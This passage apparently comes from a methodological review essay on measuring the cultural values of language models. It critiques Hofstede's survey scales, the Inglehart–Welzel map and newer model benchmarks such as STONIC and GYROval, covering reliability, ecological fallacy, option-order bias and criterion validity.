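The first scores came from questionnaires that IBM employees filled in between 1967 and 1973. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) puts the total at 116,000 participants from 40 countries. Hofstede and his later co-author Michael Minkov admitted that the questionnaire "had not really been composed for the purpose of reflecting international differences" (quoted in Gerlach and Eriksson, *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, 2021). Hofstede picked out the useful items afterwards.

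Hofstede averaged the answers within each country and used factor analysis to group items whose averages rose and fell together across countries. This produced four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation came from a survey of Chinese values by Michael Harris Bond, and indulgence came from World Values Survey items on happiness, freedom and leisure.

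Hofstede compared employees in the same seven occupational categories to limit other differences between the samples, but some samples were very small. The scores for the Arabic-speaking region are based on 141 answers from seven countries, 79 from the late 1960s and 62 from the early 1970s. Hofstede left these countries out of his 1980 book because each had too few respondents, and later pooled them into a single region.

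### Why the dimensions describe countries and not people

Survey items can correlate across countries without correlating among the people of any one country. Suppose four people in each of three countries rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often employees fear contradicting their boss (item 1) and how strongly they themselves agree that bosses should decide alone (item 2).

| Country | Answers to items 1 and 2 | Average, item 1 | Average, item 2 |
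|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2), (4, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| C | (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3), (5, 5) | 4 | 4 |

The country averages correlate perfectly, so a researcher could reasonably combine the two items into a country score. Within each country the correlation is zero, so someone in B who reports a lot of fear is no more likely than others in B to want bosses to decide alone. Concluding otherwise from the country averages would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between the individuals in them.

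The example also shows that a person's score is a poor guide to their country. If the score is the sum of the two answers, country B averages 6. Four of the twelve people score exactly 6, but only two of them live in B. Geert Hofstede BV similarly warns that people who calculate their own scores on the real questionnaire cannot separate the influence of the culture they grew up in from that of their own character.

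A model that answers the VSM is in the same position as one of these twelve people. Some model studies have overlooked the distinction. For example, *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (2023) describes the questionnaire as a way to evaluate an individual's cultural values, a use that the VSM's official conditions exclude.

### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's replies

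In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticised the whole approach, and Hofstede replied the same year. Eringa, Caudron and colleagues summarise the exchange in a study of business students from five countries.

McSweeney objected that nations are poor units for measuring culture. Hofstede agreed that they are not ideal but said they are often the only units available. That was a fair defence of a project that depended on a company's national subsidiaries, but it is weaker for comparing a model with people today, because large surveys now record each respondent's education, income and religion as well as their country.

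Hofstede again conceded part of the criticism about questionnaires, agreeing that surveys should not be the only instrument. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* similarly treats questionnaire answers as one kind of behaviour from which researchers infer values, and not always as literal truth. Hofstede responded to the question of whether a handful of dimensions is enough by inviting other researchers to propose more.

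Critics have also questioned whether one company's staff can represent a nation. Gerlach and Eriksson describe the IBM sample as mostly male, highly educated and well paid. Hofstede argues that he needed samples that differed only in nationality, and a shared employer helps with that. If IBM's Danish and Japanese staff are unusual in the same way, the difference between them can still reflect a difference between Denmark and Japan. But this argument supports only comparisons between countries. Each group's own level may still differ from its country's, and an alignment score measures a model's distance from that level.

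The age of the data raises the same problem. Hofstede replied that national cultures have centuries-old roots and that replications showed no loss of validity. Van Hoorn and Maseland (2021) provide decent support for this in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* They rebuilt the dimensions from World Values Survey data for two birth cohorts and found that individualism and indulgence had risen and power distance had fallen, but countries had largely kept their relative positions.

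If countries' scores change but their relative positions stay stable, old scores are still useful for comparing countries with each other, but less reliable for comparing a model with those countries. Suppose two countries scored 40 and 60 on individualism and both have since risen by 15 points, to 55 and 75. The gap is still 20 points, but a model that scores 58 is closer to the second country on the old figures and to the first on the new ones.

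### How well the questionnaire performs

Hofstede's 1980 study reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for its three power distance items and 0.77 for its six individualism items, calculated across countries. Both figures are good, but Hofstede chose the items using the same data, which tends to make a scale look more consistent than it will be in a new sample. Later versions of the VSM also replaced many of the items.

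In 2001, Spector, Cooper and Sparks published a test of the 1994 version in 23 countries. According to Gerlach and Eriksson, they found generally poor alphas, some of them negative. Hofstede answered that the scales had to be reliable because the country scores were known to be valid, and that badly matched samples might explain the result. Spector and Cooper then controlled for the samples' demographics and found no improvement.

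Gerlach and Eriksson tested three scales from the current 2013 version on 22,863 people in 57 countries, about four fifths of them students. They repeated the analysis on a more uniform group of 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. They also compared the full sample's country scores with the published ones.

| Measure | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, everyone | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
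| Alpha, young female students | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with published country scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Across the whole sample, the average correlation between a scale's four items, calculated from alpha, is about 0.01 for individualism, −0.12 for power distance and 0.10 for indulgence. Items that are supposed to measure the same dimension are therefore almost unrelated.

Response style may explain some of the low alpha. In a country where people call everything important, answers to two of the power distance items shift in the same direction, so the items conflict once the researcher reverses one of them. That would lower alpha without harming the index, because the shifts cancel when the index is calculated. But a sound index should still have matched the published scores, and the correlation for power distance was only 0.17.

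Students may also be poor judges of questions about bosses, and some of the published scores are half a century old. To check their samples, Gerlach and Eriksson compared the same participants' autonomy values with nationally representative World Values Survey data and found a correlation of 0.65 across 46 countries. Because the samples could reproduce one known difference between countries, the VSM itself is probably responsible for much of the poor match with the published scores. The only power distance item that resembles an original IBM item is about having two bosses. It correlated at 0.54 with the published scores, much better than the full scale.

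The other evidence against the dimensions comes from one of Hofstede's collaborators. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2021), Minkov and Kaasa used work-related questions put to more than 50,000 people in 47 countries and failed to replicate either uncertainty avoidance or masculinity. Together, the two studies cast doubt on five of the six dimensions, or at least on how researchers measure them.

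### What defenders can still say

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Taras and colleagues found that replications matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, although the match weakened over time. Many of those replications used other questionnaires, so the differences could be real even if the VSM measures them poorly. Gerlach and Eriksson report a reviewer's suggestion that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. Taras and colleagues looked for unpublished work but did not test for this bias.

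Minkov has rebuilt the dimensions rather than abandoned them. The Culture Factor Group's *Frequently asked questions* describes scoring countries as an ongoing process, and the group's latest scores come from a new study that he guided. The revision sharply lowered the individualism score of the United States, which the IBM data may have overstated.

Revising a bad score is sensible, but it makes older alignment results hard to interpret. Luther and Brown call an average distance of up to 15 points per dimension a strong alignment and one of 15 to 20 points a soft alignment. GPT-4o's average distance from the United States was 14.4. If a single US dimension score moved by 30 points, that average could rise by 5, which would turn the strong alignment into a soft one without any change in the model. Even before this revision, there were two versions of the scores. Geert Hofstede BV's *Dimension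 data matrix* offers the original figures, some above 100, and a second set with the outlying values trimmed.

A more basic defence is that nations are a meaningful unit of comparison. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov argue that national culture works like a gravitational field around which individuals cluster, and that it has a stronger effect than demographic divisions within a country or religions shared across borders. This would justify comparing a model with national averages of some kind, though not necessarily with Hofstede's.

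### The conditions of use, applied to models

The VSM's manual specifies matched samples of at least 20 respondents each, preferably 50, from at least ten countries. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that the manual also prohibits comparing new scores with the published ones.

Hofstede applied that last rule to human respondents in 2013. Fischer and Al-Issa had given the 1994 version to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in Sharjah, and were surprised that the scores differed from those of the IBM employees. Hofstede replied that the two samples were not comparable and that similar scores would have been more surprising. The comparison among the seven student groups was more or less valid, because those groups were matched.

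Model studies usually repeat the mistake he was criticising, and a language model is much less like an IBM employee than a student is. Some have tried to meet the numerical requirements. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave the VSM to eight models, both with no assigned country and with each of six countries assigned. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) gave six models personas that combined nine nationalities, two genders and three ages.

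| Study | "Respondents" per sample | Samples | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luther and Brown | 20 runs | 36 | Published scores, 2 countries |
| *The American Ghost in the Machine* | 50 runs | 56 | Published scores, 6 countries |
| Zhong and colleagues | 6 personas | 9 per model | Published scores, 9 countries |

*The American Ghost in the Machine* counts its 56 combinations of model and prompt as populations and notes that this far exceeds the minimum of ten. But the 56 samples come from eight models, and none of the samples matches the people whose answers produced the published scores.

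Zhong and colleagues do not meet the rules' numerical requirements, but they come closer to the rules' purpose. Their simulated Germans and simulated Japanese, for example, would have the same ages and genders, and one of their main measures is how much the simulated nations differ from one another. These differences were much smaller than those between the real nations. However, the researchers fixed the answers to the two health questions at 3, because a model has no health. Those questions supply one of the two differences in the uncertainty avoidance formula, so that difference was always zero.

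### Whether twenty runs make a population

Running a model more times gives a better estimate of its average answer but does not add respondents, because the answers differ only through sampling noise. Twenty Danes give different answers because they have had different upbringings, jobs and bosses.

A researcher can also set how much a model's runs disagree by changing the temperature, which can change the model's score as well. Human surveys have no such setting. Luther and Brown used a temperature of 2 to get the variety of answers they would expect from a country's population. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives the answer 1 a probability of 90% and each of the answers 2 to 5 a probability of 2.5%, for an average answer of 1.25. At temperature 2, the probability of answer 1 falls to 60%, each of the others rises to 10%, and the average rises to 2.0. If the item has a weight of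 35 in Hofstede's formula, the index shifts by about 26 points.

Treating each model as a respondent avoids this problem, because a "Chinese sample" would then consist of models from Chinese developers. But there are few independent models, and it is not obvious which answers should count as Chinese. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen's responses in Chinese came close to China's Hofstede scores, while DeepSeek's differed and showed the highest indulgence of any model in the study. The paper suggests that the two models probably capture different but equally valid perspectives on Chinese culture. China is varied enough for that to be possible, but if both a match and a mismatch with the published scores count as Chinese, comparing a model with those scores can't show whether its values are Chinese.

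### How much people differ within a country

In the three-country example, differences between countries account for 40% of the variation in each item, and differences among people within a country account for the other 60%. Real countries overlap more. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them.

This is compatible with real national differences. Suppose scores within each of two countries have a standard deviation of 1, and the countries' averages are 0.5 apart. A survey of 1,000 people in each would easily detect the difference. But country would account for only about 6% of the variation, and a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other only 64% of the time. Akaliyski and colleagues can therefore be right that nations matter, even if Fischer and Schwartz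 are also right that nationality is a poor predictor of any one person's values.

A model's closeness to the Danish average is weak evidence that it resembles Danes in particular, because many Swedes, Germans and Bulgarians may be just as close to that average.

### Comparing models with individual Europeans

The best available test of how much country matters is an August 2026 study from Ghent University. Wightman and colleagues scored how close ten models' answers were to those of individual European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries. Each model answered each of 47 questions 20 times, and they used its most common answer to each. Closeness on a question is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the respondent's divided by the number of options.

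Country of residence alone explained 7.3% of the variation in how closely people agreed with Mistral Large and 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, with most of the other models between 15% and 22%. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income, religion and age, explained about as much as country did. Together, country and these characteristics explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

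Averaged over the ten models, the largest gap between countries was 0.090, between Sweden at the top and Bulgaria at the bottom. That is a little under half a step on a five-point question. The gap was 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, 0.039 between people who felt most and least comfortable with their household income, and about 0.010 between women and men. There was also a noticeable jump from a master's degree to a doctorate.

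Wightman and colleagues tested whether Sweden leads only because it has more of the kinds of people who agree with models. They reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had a similar social make-up, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Social make-up therefore does not fully explain the differences between countries, which supports Akaliyski's side of the argument.

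The social pattern was also largely the same across Europe, since letting the effects of personal characteristics vary by country improved the predictions only moderately. A model that is closest to Sweden is therefore usually also closer to well-educated Bulgarians than to other Bulgarians, which the label "Swedish" leaves out.

The relative influence of country and personal characteristics depended on the questions. On the 21 PVQ items, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less than personal characteristics did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions about current issues partly reflect a country's political climate and media, while the PVQ covers more abstract priorities. There is less reason to compare models with countries in a study of "values" in Schwartz's sense than in a study of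 views on gay rights or European unification.

These percentages concern closeness to a model, not variation in values. Two people can be equally far from a model even if one is much more conservative than the model and the other much more radical. The sample is also almost entirely European, and country might well explain more in a survey that included Ethiopia and Japan.

### Whether a few dimensions predict the rest

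People often infer from a narrow result, such as a Danish-looking score on power distance, that a model is culturally Danish. Khan and colleagues tested whether this inference is sound. They took 65 countries with published scores on all six Hofstede dimensions and used software to group those with similar scores. Then they regrouped the countries using every possible subset of the dimensions. To see whether models behave the same way, they divided the countries among five models and had each model answer the VSM as people from its assigned countries.

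They measured the agreement between two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. With only one or two dimensions, agreement with the full grouping was near chance for both real and simulated countries. With most of the dimensions, it rose above 0.8. Indulgence contributed most to reproducing the grouping of real countries and masculinity least, while for the simulated ones uncertainty avoidance contributed most and long-term orientation least.

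The poor result for small subsets is convincing, and it applies to people as much as to models. A country that resembles Denmark on power distance may not resemble it in general. This is partly by design, since a dimension that the others could predict would be redundant.

The good result for large subsets is much weaker evidence, because the full grouping is itself based on the dimensions under test. Even if all six scores were random numbers, a grouping based on five of them would resemble one based on all six. Using some dimensions to predict the ones left out would be a fairer test. The results for models have a further weakness. Different models played different countries, so two simulated countries might be grouped together because the same model answered for both.

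### Whether the Inglehart–Welzel map does better

The map avoids several of these problems. Its country positions come from samples of whole adult populations rather than one company's staff, and new survey waves can replace old ones. Gerlach and Eriksson also found a match for autonomy values, which suggests that at least some World Values Survey measures reproduce better than the VSM's.

The map's weights describe differences between countries, because principal component analysis derives them from national averages. Items on the same axis may correlate across countries but not among people within any one country, as in the example with bosses. Applying the weights to a single respondent, human or model, is therefore doubtful even if the items mean the same thing in every country.

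The map also reduces each country to a point, so it does not show how much Finns differ from one another or how far they overlap with Ethiopians. This matters more for a claim that a model is closest to Finland than for the broad self-expression result.

Researchers could check a claim that a model's values match a particular country's with data they already have, by applying the same weights to individual respondents' answers and plotting the respondents alongside the model. If 12% of Finns and 9% of Ethiopians fell within some chosen distance of the model, the model would still be closer to Finland, but few people would describe its values as Finnish.

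## Whether survey answers predict what a model writes and chooses

If one model reliably rates the justifiability of abortion at 6 and another at 3, and those ratings reflect values, the two models should also differ when a user asks what to do about an unwanted pregnancy or a teacher asks for a summary of the abortion debate. If both models write much the same thing, the difference in their ratings has no practical importance outside surveys.

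Criterion validity is how well a score predicts what it should predict outside the test, which psychologists call the criterion. A theory test for drivers has criterion validity if people who do well on it later have fewer accidents. A model's survey answers could have criterion validity even if it made no sense to compare them with any country's. For most users, criterion validity matters most, because they read a model's advice and never see its survey answers.

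### What could serve as a criterion

| Criterion | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Which values appear in the model's answer to an open question | A person or another model has to decide which values a text expresses |
| Advice | What the model recommends to someone with a problem | Good advice depends on the user's values as well as the model's |
| Choices in scenarios | Which of two actions the model picks | The format is still multiple choice, so the same response bias can affect both the survey and the criterion |

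A task used to test whether survey answers predict a model's behavior can be as unstable as the survey itself. For example, in the cover-letter task that Khan and colleagues used, asking for reasons changed some of the models' ratings considerably.

People's values and actions are only loosely linked. Someone who cares about the environment may still throw a bottle in the wrong bin because they are in a hurry or the right bin is too far away. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) cites research on this, including a study of recycling among undergraduates in Hong Kong.

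Part of the looseness is statistical. Apart from chance, the correlation between a score and a criterion cannot exceed

√(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion).

If a single act, such as one donation, has a reliability of 0.25, its correlation with a score from the 40-item PVQ (average alpha 0.64) cannot exceed √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40, even if the value is the only lasting influence on how much people give. A correlation of 0.3 with a single act would therefore be a respectable result for people, and should be considered one for a model too.

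Averaging over many acts raises the maximum correlation between survey answers and behaviour. By the formula for alpha, 100 such acts have a combined reliability of 0.97, which allows a correlation of up to 0.79. Researchers can easily observe a model a hundred times, so measurement error is a less plausible explanation for a weak correlation with its average behaviour than for a weak correlation with one choice.

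### Removing the answer options

The simplest test is to ask the survey question without its options and see whether the answer stays the same. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick an option. Without that requirement, the models gave substantively different answers, and their answers changed again in a more realistic open-ended setting.

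Those models are now old, and the test is a political quiz rather than a value survey, but researchers still use it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the choice by citing evidence that models lean the same way on different political questionnaires, and it limits its conclusions to positions on the test. This agreement is some evidence that the results aren't a fluke of wording. But if every questionnaire forces a choice, the agreement can't show what a model does when it is free not to choose.

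A model that picks a side in a forced-choice survey may decline to take one in free text. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check from CDEval, an earlier benchmark that also offers two defensible options. When GPT-4 answered in free text instead, five of six answers favoured neither option, so the forced choice had turned a balanced position into a preference.

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) ran the same kind of test on value surveys and concluded, more favourably, that models match national cultures better without forced options. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on the ten map questions and Hofstede's 24 items in four formats. GPT-4o then matched each free-text answer to a survey option. In a manual check of 200 answers, 95.7% of the matches were accurate.

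One of the scores for the map questions gives partial credit, so an answer one step away on a four-point scale earns two thirds of a point. These percentages are averages over the five models with English prompts.

| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the usual order | 69.2 | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Options reversed | 70.9 | 72.9 | 55.1 |
| Open question, "take a clear stance" | 60.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
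| Open question, "feel free to express yourself" | 72.4 | 71.6 | 66.8 |

The improvement is clear only for the United States. For Germany, asking for a clear stance gave the worst match of the four formats. One of the two open formats scored best in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, but that would happen about half the time by chance. The preprint's Bengali results can't resolve this, because the figures for three of the formats repeat the English figures for Bangladesh, shifted by one column.

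The Hofstede items show a similar pattern. For the United States, the average correlation between the models' six dimension scores and the published scores rose from 0.35 in the usual format to 0.77 and 0.75 in the two open formats. For Bangladesh, the correlation was 0.38 in the usual format and no higher in either open format. For Germany, it was slightly negative in all three formats.

Every prompt also told the model to answer as a person from the country in question, so the study tested role-play rather than the models' default answers. One possible reason for the American result is that models with more room to write return to their default answers, which often resemble American opinion. There is stronger evidence that the format changes the answer. GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh fell from 85.0 to 61.9 when the researchers reversed the options.

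The open formats also produced answers that fit no option, mostly about God and abortion. One model described abortion as a choice to be "left up to the individual woman" after she has talked to a doctor and the people close to her. This is a fairly liberal position, but it doesn't correspond to any number from 1 to 10. A survey that requires a number might record it as a 6, a 10 or a refusal.

### Comparing values with donations and actions

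In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) compared questionnaire answers with a simple behaviour. They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's novels. After a short conversation about an unrelated topic, such as chess or grammar, each character either answered the 40-item PVQ or decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. The researchers repeated the donation decision with 100 beggars who differed in name, gender and fictional race.

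For the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) donated more, as expected, and those who scored higher on power and achievement donated less. But the correlations were weak. Even for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, one of the most stable models, the correlation between benevolence and donations was below 0.3.

Much of this weakness probably comes from unstable measurement. When the conversation topic changed, this model's value scores for the characters correlated at only 0.43, and its donations at 0.31. Treating these figures as reliabilities limits the correlation between scores and donations to about √(0.43 × 0.31) = 0.37, so a correlation a little below 0.3 would be most of what was possible. The limit is approximate because the researchers paired answers and donations that followed the same topic.

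The study therefore doesn't show that PVQ answers are unrelated to behaviour. It also provides little evidence about the models' own values, since the differences in generosity were between personas, Gandalf and an orc. Without a persona, Mixtral ranked the ten values in much the same order whatever the conversation topic, with an average correlation of 0.84. Nobody compared that ranking with donations made without a persona.

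Shen and colleagues tested many more values, 56 in all. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to create settings such as health in Nigeria, and asked seven models how much they agreed with each value in each setting. The models then chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. For "social power" in German politics, the action expressing the value was to assert one's opinions forcefully and interrupt others in debates.

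The researchers describe the resulting gaps as alarming, mainly because of low F1 scores, which ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The F1 score here counts only the cases in which the model rejected the value in at least one of the two tasks. Suppose that out of 100 values, a model accepts 75 in both tasks, rejects 10 in both, and is inconsistent on 15. Its statements and actions match 85% of the time, but

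F1 = (2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 15) = 0.57.

The mismatch rates were between 14% and 19%. If a model accepted three quarters of the values in each task, but its answers in one task were unrelated to its answers in the other, the rate would be 37.5%. Most models were therefore clearly more consistent than chance. The main exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rejected the value but chose the action that expressed it in 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, so it probably favoured one kind of action almost regardless of what it had stated.

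Even a good match on this task would be modest evidence of criterion validity. A language model wrote the actions to illustrate the values, so a model can give consistent answers by detecting "social power" in both, even if it has no tendency to dominate anyone. The model also only selects a sentence describing an action, and its choice has no consequences.

### The same situation as a rating, a choice and a text

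The most thorough comparison is *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, August 2026), which gave 5,144 situations from four existing collections to 35 configurations, meaning models with fixed settings. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses, shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers without seeing any options. They also took the 40-item PVQ. All the models had open weights, so the strongest commercial ones are missing.

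Ratings predicted choices fairly well. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for this test, mainly because models without instruction training often didn't follow the required format. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher in all four collections. Ten also passed every check the researchers set in advance, and these chose the higher-rated response at a median rate of 73%, where chance would be 50%. The highest rate was 86%, from Qwen3.6 27B, one of the newest models in the study.

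The researchers used software to score every response and free answer on Schwartz's ten values, then ranked the values for each model and task. The rankings agreed less as the tasks became less alike.

| Comparison | Configurations | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 23 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | 0.44 |
| PVQ and free text | 14 | 0.04 |

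Of the figures in this literature, the one in the last row counts most against treating a PVQ profile as a description of a model, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Didenko and colleagues take it to mean that the two measures in that row have virtually no relationship. The figure comes from 14 configurations, each correlation covers only ten values, and the individual results ranged from −0.18 to 0.46. The PVQ items also have no counterparts among the situations, whereas the other rows compare answers about the same situations.

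On average, for example, the models ranked universalism second of the ten values on the PVQ but ninth in free text. The software found it in only 4.5% of the free answers, though nearly all of those answers supported it. Few of the situations concerned nature or humanity as a whole, so its low free-text rank mostly reflects the choice of situations. In the published averages over all the models, the PVQ and free-text rankings correlate at 0.15, or 0.37 without universalism.

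The result for self-direction, or independent thought and action, is harder to dismiss. Self-direction ranked first on the PVQ, and the software found it in free text more often than any other value, but the text supported it much less consistently than it supported benevolence or security. Models that rated independence highly on a questionnaire often wrote advice that leaned towards caution. A person might do the same, but a reader who had seen only the questionnaire would not have expected cautious advice.

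In one situation, about a divorce, GLM-4.7 favored different advice depending on the task. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between pairs of responses, it preferred a different one, regardless of the order in which they were shown. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended consulting a divorce attorney and making a plan. All of this advice is reasonable, but averaging it into one set of values would not accurately describe any of the three results.

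The models also strongly preferred their own earlier answers to the responses written for the study. Chetvergov and colleagues take this as evidence of continuity in behaviour, but it could reflect style as much as values, since a model may favour text that sounds like its own.

### Tests designed for models

Some researchers have stopped adapting human questionnaires and built instruments for models. The strongest argument for this is that people mostly use models to discuss particular problems. But the new instruments need evidence of validity as much as the adapted questionnaires do.

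*Value Portrait*, one of the four collections in the comparison above, has 104 everyday situations with five possible responses each. The model rates how similar each response is to its own thoughts. To score the answers, the researchers had people rate the same responses and fill in psychological questionnaires. If people who valued security tended to endorse a response, a model that endorses it gets a higher security score.

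This gives each item a tested link to values in people, which few other instruments for models have. Applying that link to a model assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a response signals the same value in a model as in a person. Models' ratings also predicted their choices less well on these situations, where the median model chose the response it had rated higher 62% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% in the other three collections.

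Generative psychometrics measures values from any text the model has written, rather than from answers to fixed survey items. One program extracts statements that may express a value. A second, ValueLlama, labels whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The evidence for the method's validity is mainly its labelling accuracy. On 200 held-out items, ValueLlama labelled relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and support or opposition correctly 91.5% of the time. Trained annotators accepted more than 85% of the extracted statements.

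Accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. When Chetvergov and colleagues applied the method to their free answers, it found no value in 47% of them. FULCRA, a rival program, found several values in almost every answer. The researchers had three annotators label each answer in a sample of 200. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). FULCRA's labels came closest to the majority's, though the comparison covered only 91 answers. A claim that a model's writing "expresses security" therefore depends partly on which program labelled it.

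*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* introduced DOVE in 2026, which also starts from open-ended writing. As the title indicates, DOVE uses a codebook of values and compares distributions instead of single answers. That could avoid one fault of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which compares a single respondent with a national average. Like a survey alignment score, however, the result describes how close a model is to a culture. A close match in essays about family would not show whether the model expresses the same values when advising someone who is deciding whether to move away from their parents.

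A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting a model's answer from the numbers the model computes internally while processing a question. If the formula predicts well, researchers can turn it into a direction, add that direction to the model's internal state, and see whether the answer changes. Dang, Kieu and Masud did this for cultural values, using scenarios that three experts and 65 other people helped check.

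Didenko and colleagues also used their own scenarios to probe four open models. The probes predicted the model's answer correctly 68% to 97% of the time, compared with 52% to 90% for always guessing the model's more common answer. Adding the corresponding direction to a model's activations reversed between half and all of its choices, depending on the model and the axis. The internal signal therefore influences the choice and is not merely a by-product of it.

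What the signal represents is less clear. In three of the four models, the intervention worked as well at the first layer, where the model has done little with the text, as it did at later layers. The researchers also left out the control scenarios that could have shown whether the direction was specific to values. Chetvergov and colleagues found that probes trained to predict choices did worse than a shuffled baseline when tested on a new collection of situations. A probe that detects a general value should work on more than one collection.

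### GYROval and the evidence for stable rankings

GYROval, the September 2026 benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, offers the best evidence that models have stable value orientations. It contains 224 scenarios, one for every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight facets of the map's two axes. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behaviour. The facets include scepticism and defiance on the secular axis, and autonomy and equality on the emancipative axis. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it picks the secular or emancipative option.

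The researchers ranked the models separately in each role and topic. They also ranked eleven of the twenty models in Russian and at a second temperature. They then measured how well the rankings agreed. Because each role and topic has its own scenarios, those rankings would differ somewhat by chance even if the models were perfectly stable. The researchers therefore estimated how high the correlation would be in that case.

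| What changes | Axis | Average rank correlation | Expected with perfect stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Emancipative | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Secular | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Language | Emancipative | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Language | Secular | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Topic | Emancipative | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Topic | Secular | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Role | Emancipative | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Role | Secular | 0.35 | 0.56 |

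Every ranking agreed better than chance, so the broad order of the models was preserved. But agreement fell clearly short of perfect stability in every row except topic on the secular axis, seven of the eight. Whether this counts as stable depends on whether the standard is chance, which Didenko and colleagues mainly used, or perfect stability. Trhlik and colleagues used the stricter standard when they measured other traits in nine models across five contexts of use. They found agreement in a similar range and concluded that the rankings were not invariant.

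Other studies found large effects of language, but in this one, switching to Russian moved the average model by only about 3 percentage points on the emancipative axis. An earlier study by the same group, which used short Hofstede-style questions, found that language often mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers suspect that concrete scenarios reduce the effect of language. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and different theories of values.

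Scores changed much more than ranks. Averaged over the models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 55% in scientific scenarios and 76% in family ones, and it varied by 22 points between roles. The models' overall scores spanned 29 points, so the role mattered almost as much as the model. Some models were far steadier than others, with DeepSeek v3.2's emancipative score varying by 7 points across the four roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 46.

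The rows for role are the closest thing in GYROval to a test of criterion validity. They show how well a model's judgement of other people's conduct, which resembles a survey answer, correlates with its choices as an adviser or agent. On the emancipative axis, models' rankings are moderately consistent across roles. On the secular axis, the average correlation is 0.35, so a model's rank in one role is a poor guide to its rank in another.

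#### How a preference for the second option could produce stable ranks

In GYROval's fixed order, the option that raised the score came second in 91.5% of the classifiable scenarios. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks the second option with probability p. If the 91.5% figure holds throughout, its expected score is

0.915 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p) = 0.085 + 0.83p.

Three such models with p at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 would score 54%, 62% and 75%. Their ranking would be stable across roles, topics and languages because the formula does not depend on the scenario. But the ranking would measure only a preference for the second option. A preference for longer or more cautious wording would have the same effect, since the second options were on average slightly longer and contained more hedges.

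Real models do respond to the content. Sonar Pro picked the second option 35% of the time as an agent and 68% of the time when judging others, which a fixed preference for one position cannot explain. But such a preference can still distort a ranking just by adding a constant amount to each model's score.

Results from the open models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested give an idea of how large the effect of option order could be. It was significant in all 18 configurations with enough data, typically at 7 or 8 percentage points. The two most extreme configurations leaned in opposite directions and were 27 points apart. In GYROval, that difference alone would separate two models by about 22 points, most of the benchmark's 29-point range. The two newest models had smaller biases of about 3 and 6 points, which would be enough to reorder the middle of the GYROval table but not to swap its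 ends.

Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but the records don't include its size or which models took part. They plan to rerun some models with the options in both orders. The usual 30 runs per scenario gave nearly identical results, so 15 runs in each order would have provided more information without adding any runs. The fixed order also makes the probing results ambiguous, because a direction that makes a model choose the secular option could be a direction that makes it choose the second one.

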